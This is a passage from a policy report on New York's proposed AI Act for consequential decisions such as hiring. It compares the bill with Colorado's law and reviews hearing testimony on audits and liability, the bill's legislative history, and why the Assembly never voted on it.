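Colorado's new law would be better for the applicant with the gap in one respect, because it requires an explanation that New York's bill does not. If the employer rejected her, it would have 30 days to explain in plain language what role the tool played. She could then ask for the tool's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. The answers could show that the tool had used her employment history, though they might not reveal that the gap was the problem.

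Colorado also defines human review more clearly. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence, which here would presumably include her résumé, and must not default to the tool's output. New York's definition contains neither requirement. But Colorado requires employers to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and an employer with 950 rejected applicants might argue that reviewing them all would not be commercially reasonable. New York's 2026 version requires review of every decision, without this exception, although it is unclear how thorough the review must be.

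The employer would also get more information from the vendor in Colorado, where a developer must describe the tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations to its customers and give them instructions for human review. Under the 2026 version of New York's bill, the vendor would report similar information to the state instead.

The last difference is who pays when a developer and a deployer are both partly at fault. Chris Gilrein of TechNet, a technology industry group, told New York's January 2026 hearing that dividing responsibility between the two was what made Colorado's act so difficult to implement. According to the New York State Senate, Gonzalez answered that her bill holds each company accountable for the part of the process it controls. But the bill's clause on legal responsibility doesn't divide the blame. It makes "the covered deployer or covered developer" responsible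 for the quality and accuracy of all the decisions.

Colorado's replacement law does divide liability between the vendor and the employer. People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, and the court allocates fault according to each one's share in the violation. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the tool in a way the vendor intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also generally voids contract terms that make one company pay damages for the other's discrimination, so a large vendor could not use its standard contract to pass that cost to a small employer.

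## Who supported and opposed the bill, and why is it not law?

Much of the public argument over the New York AI Act took place at the Senate hearing on January 15, 2026. Of the twenty witnesses, thirteen supported the bill or its principles and six objected to large parts of it. Zillow's witness took no formal position.

Those numbers don't measure the bill's popularity. Gonzalez chaired the hearing, and witnesses could speak only by invitation, according to the New York State Senate's *Public Hearing* (2026). Her report is also the fullest account of what they said. Some groups published their testimony separately, and one group's testimony reads rather differently from her summary of it.

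### Who stood where

The privacy research group EPIC backed the bill early and commended Gonzalez the day after the Senate first passed it (EPIC, 2025). Its counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing that the private right of action was essential. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the Consumer Federation of America, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project and New Economy Project also testified in support. Rahnold Thomas of the NAACP's New York State Conference strongly supported the rules on transparency and audits.

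According to the New York State Senate, both union witnesses clearly supported the bill. Odetty Tineo of DC 37 liked its focus on high-risk uses but also wanted employers to have to bargain with unions before using AI in high-risk employment settings.

The other union, CWA District 1, represents 145,000 communications and other workers. Its written submission, *TESTIMONY* (2026), recommends two other bills by name, one on AI in the workplace and one on AI in journalism, but never mentions the New York AI Act. Its witness, Mia McDonald, did praise the act's notice rule when a senator asked about hospital patients. The union clearly shares the act's aims, but the act does not seem to have been its priority.

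Most of the opponents were business groups, and their objections differed. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, which represents makers of business software, agreed that the law should require impact assessments and risk programs for high-risk uses, but she opposed outside audits and private lawsuits. The Business Council of New York State opposed the whole bill.

### Are existing discrimination laws enough?

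Opponents pointed out that discrimination is already illegal in New York, whether a person or a machine causes it. Alex Spyropoulos of Tech:NYC, which represents 550 technology companies, wanted the attorney general to review existing law and propose wording to fill any gaps. He also suggested funding her office to test AI tools with secret shoppers, as fair-housing groups test landlords. To test a hiring tool, the office might submit pairs of résumés that differ only in a gap for illness. Chris Gilrein of TechNet also preferred to update existing laws where someone could identify a specific gap.

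Alex Peña of the Partnership for New York City also wanted a review first. In *Partnership Testimony on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Consequential Decisions* (2026), he asked whether AI creates "a real, measurable enforcement gap that current laws and current tools cannot reach". He added that AI might reduce discrimination, because a company can record and check a tool's inputs, while human bias often leaves no record.

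The Business Council of New York State claims that the attorney general's office agrees that existing discrimination laws apply to AI. The council quotes testimony that the office enforces those laws and monitors companies' use of large language models in employment, health care, housing and education. This suggests that the office thinks it can bring some AI cases, but it does not show that the office considers current law sufficient or opposed the bill.

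Gonzalez replied that Uber's facial recognition had removed drivers whose faces allegedly didn't match its records, and that Meta's advertising algorithm had steered Black users toward lower-quality for-profit colleges. She asked how secret shoppers would have prevented this. Her examples suggest that existing law did not deter the companies, but they don't show that it could not cover what they did, because people also break adequate laws.

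Williams had a better argument, that people cannot use their rights if they don't know AI played a part in a decision. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America added that such cases come to light almost entirely through journalists and whistleblowers. On this view, the problem is a lack of evidence, which a review of what the law prohibits would not solve.

Supporters also argued that existing laws require intent to discriminate, which AI lacks. This argument, which Gonzalez's report repeats in its conclusion, is at least partly wrong. Senator Julia Salazar observed at the same hearing that a company can violate fair-housing law through discriminatory impact alone.

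Senator Gustavo Rivera asked Spyropoulos whether companies had argued in court that existing law doesn't apply to their AI tools. Spyropoulos couldn't say. A similar dispute is over whether employment law covers Workday. Opponents of the bill can point out that the court let the claims proceed under existing law, while supporters can point out that the case is still undecided more than three years after it began.

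Senator Michelle Hinchey accused the industry witnesses of contradicting themselves by calling existing state law adequate while asking for a national AI standard. The accusation is a little unfair, because someone can think that ordinary discrimination law is enough and that any special rules for AI should be national. But that position offers very little to people who need such rules if Congress does not write them.

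Maren Hurley-Matz of New Economy Project pointed to a 2024 letter from the state's Department of Financial Services, which told insurers to show that they were not using proxies for protected traits and to disclose their use of AI. She wanted similar duties in other industries. The letter supports her case because it suggests that a regulator found general civil-rights law too vague for AI. It also supports the opponents somewhat, because the department issued it as guidance without a new AI statute.

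### Can outside audits work without a settled standard?

Peña's main complaint about the audits was that the bill never explains what it means to pass one. Pensyl said that no professional body certifies AI auditors and that giving them access to a system could expose trade secrets and personal data. Spyropoulos predicted that companies would choose auditors who gave favorable results.

The Business Council went further and wrote that no accredited firms exist. But its own memo quotes the prices of Schellman, one of the first firms accredited to certify companies under the ISO 42001 standard. Those audits don't test a tool for bias, so the council could still argue, more narrowly, that no firms are accredited to do that.

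The bill's supporters disagreed about how ready the field of AI auditing is. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, said that auditors can test whether a system works without understanding its internals, much as scientists test drugs. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that companies that don't know how to audit their products shouldn't release them, but also that her field is small, underfunded and overworked. Automated tests are cheap to run widely but may reveal nothing about a particular use. Testing by people is better suited to the context but costs more.

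Corinne Worthington of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project supported the bill but agreed with Peña on the central point. She said that nobody can use the federal risk framework cited in the 2025 version to determine whether an algorithm passes or fails. She proposed that the attorney general or a new commission write a New York standard. She and Peña mainly disagreed about timing, since he wanted clear criteria before the state required audits and she wanted the bill to start the process of writing them.

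Under the 2026 version of the bill, the attorney general may write audit rules but doesn't have to, so the audit requirement could take effect without an official standard for judging discrimination.

Sorelle Friedler of Haverford College cited federal practice as a precedent, saying that both the Biden and Trump administrations had required impact assessments, independent review and human appeals for AI that federal agencies use or buy. But she said only the Biden administration also required agencies to assess and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The precedent is therefore good evidence that companies can operate under outside review, but weaker evidence that all of them can pass a bias audit.

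New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 is a closer comparison. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes it as the first law in the country to regulate automated hiring tools in an effort to combat discrimination. Alex Alonso of the Society for Human Resource Management, which took part in the city's rulemaking, said that the law's unclear definitions slowed hiring because some employers did more than the law required and others delayed using the tools. He also warned that a rigid audit schedule could discourage companies from updating a tool to make it less biased.

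Gonzalez's report gives no figures for any of this, and Alonso was speaking for an opponent of the state bill. His account is plausible, but vague definitions might also lead an employer to decide that its tool falls outside the law and do nothing. The state bill's low threshold leaves less room for that but would also bring many more tools under the law.

### Who should answer for a bad outcome?

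The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Its letter, *Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2026), compares the developer of an AI model to the maker of a car engine. If a mechanic modifies the engine and it explodes, the mechanic is liable. The letter makes this comparison to criticize another New York law, the RAISE Act, and then raises a similar concern about S1169.

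The comparison to a mechanic working on an engine fits an employer that retrains a vendor's tool or uses it for something the vendor forbade. It fits much less well if the tool already marked people down for illness when the employer bought it, because the employer did not cause that fault.

Ondrej Linda of Zillow put the responsibility on the deployer. He said a landlord who screens tenants with another company's tool is responsible for the results because the landlord chose the tool and acts on them. Zillow does not encourage landlords in its rental marketplace to use such tools, partly because of this risk. Linda also said Zillow checks its own systems' inputs for proxies and outputs for disparities. A landlord with one building probably couldn't run these checks on purchased software, which is a reason to hold the developer responsible as well.

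Erin Dupree of the Greater New York Hospital Association said there was no single answer. When something goes wrong in a hospital, the investigation sometimes finds that staff failed to communicate and sometimes finds a problem a vendor never disclosed.

Gilrein wanted the bill to specify when responsibility passes from the developer to a deployer that has modified the system. Worthington wanted it to state that liability is "joint and several", which would let a victim collect the full amount from either company and leave the two to divide the cost. She also asked for a rule to stop employers from escaping liability by relying on a vendor's inadequate audit. The 2026 version kept the unclear clause on legal responsibility.

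### Did the 2026 rewrite change anyone's mind?

All of these positions concern the 2025 version and may not carry over to the rewritten bill. Peña had called the private right of action the Partnership's central concern, and the Senate removed it. The rewrite met some of the business groups' other objections but kept the audits and the broad definitions.

Supporters lost more in the 2026 version, which omits the opt-out, the private right of action and the public database that Williams had endorsed. EPIC's January statement of support specifically praises the first two. EPIC might still prefer the weaker bill to no bill, but that statement isn't evidence that it does.

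The weaker second version also did slightly worse in the Senate. Republicans Pamela Helming, Jack Martins, Peter Oberacker and Anthony Palumbo voted for the first version but not the second. The voting record does not include their reasons.

### The bill's path through the Legislature

FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* lists these steps:

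| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 8, 2025 | Gonzalez introduced S1169, and it went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee |
| June 9, 2025 | The 2025 version, S1169-A, replaced the original text |
| June 12, 2025 | The Senate passed it 51–8, and it went to the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee |
| January 7, 2026 | The bill died in the Assembly and returned to the Senate |
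| May 21, 2026 | The Internet and Technology Committee sent it on to the Finance Committee |
| May 29, 2026 | The 2026 version, S1169-B, replaced the 2025 text |
| June 3, 2026 | The Senate passed it 48–13 and delivered it to the Assembly |

The bill's death in January 2026 was not final, because the Legislature works in two-year sessions. A bill that has passed only one house by the end of the first year returns to that house and keeps its number.

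If the Assembly does not pass the bill by December 31, 2026, it will expire with the two-year legislative session. Legislators would then have to introduce a new bill in 2027 and take it through committee again, and the Senate's two votes on the current bill would not count.

### Why did the Assembly not vote?

The bill reached the Assembly late in both years. In 2026 it arrived on June 3, and legislators adjourned in the first week of June, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The Assembly had only a few days to consider a text less than a week old.

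But lateness can't be the whole explanation, because the Assembly passed other AI bills that the Senate had passed about as late. In June 2025 the Senate passed Gonzalez's bill on automated decisions in government in the same week as the New York AI Act. The Assembly passed the government bill on June 16, according to QNS, a Queens news site. In 2026 the Senate passed a bill on AI in journalism on June 4, a day after the New York AI Act, and the Assembly passed the journalism bill on June 5, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*.

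The most likely explanation is that the two houses had already agreed on those bills but not on this one, though this is a guess. The New York State Senate's press release *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Holds Legislative Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers weak support. In it, Steven Otis, who chairs the Assembly's Science and Technology Committee, praised the hearing and called for clear guidelines on AI but did not endorse the bill, while Solages, its Assembly sponsor, endorsed it.

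Lobbying may be another reason the bill is not law. City & State's *State lawmakers are ready to try regulating the AI industry again* (2026) reports strong lobbying against three AI bills in 2025. Only one of them, the RAISE Act, passed that year, and the article doesn't name the other two. Route Fifty's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* says the industry also targeted a bill on disclosing AI training data, which both houses passed in 2026. So lobbying may have delayed or weakened bills without always stopping them.

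Business groups opposed the New York AI Act in memos and testimony, but this doesn't show that they persuaded the Assembly not to act on it. The evidence that they influenced the bill's text is stronger. Gonzalez held the hearing partly to adjust the bill, and some of the later deletions match what business groups had asked for, though this doesn't prove that their requests led to the deletions.

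Federal pressure seems a weaker explanation. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general urged Congress not to block state AI laws, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reports that New York's Letitia James helped lead the effort. CWA District 1 told the January hearing that a recent presidential order threatened states with "preemption and retaliation" over their AI policies. Preemption means federal law overrides state law.

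The Senate passed the New York AI Act again despite federal threats, and the Assembly passed several other AI bills the same week. The threats might have worried Assembly members more about a broad bill than about narrow ones, but their votes don't show whether that happened.

### The narrower bills that passed

The AI bills that passed both houses in 2026 mostly dealt with one product or practice each, whereas the New York AI Act covers many industries. Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored limits on chatbots that interact with children. *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the Assembly passed them unanimously. Legislators also approved a five-year moratorium on selling toys with built-in chatbots. They approved a ban on "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set prices, as well, according to *NY lawmakers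 vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (Campbell, 2026).

S8706 was the closest bill in subject to the New York AI Act. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with over 50 employees based in New York to report each year how AI affects their hiring decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026). The reports could help the state learn how AI is changing the job market, but the bill would not give rejected applicants a way to appeal.

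The governor can still veto a bill that passes both houses. On November 20, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed a bill by Gonzalez and Assemblymember Clyde Vanel that would have required generative AI services to warn users about possible errors. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Hochul called the bill's approach "one-size-fits-all" and said it might violate free-speech protections.

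The free-speech objection would be harder to make against rules on hiring or mortgages. Business groups' criticism of the New York AI Act was closer to the complaint about a single approach for every use. But the bill never reached Hochul, so her veto power can't directly explain why it isn't law.
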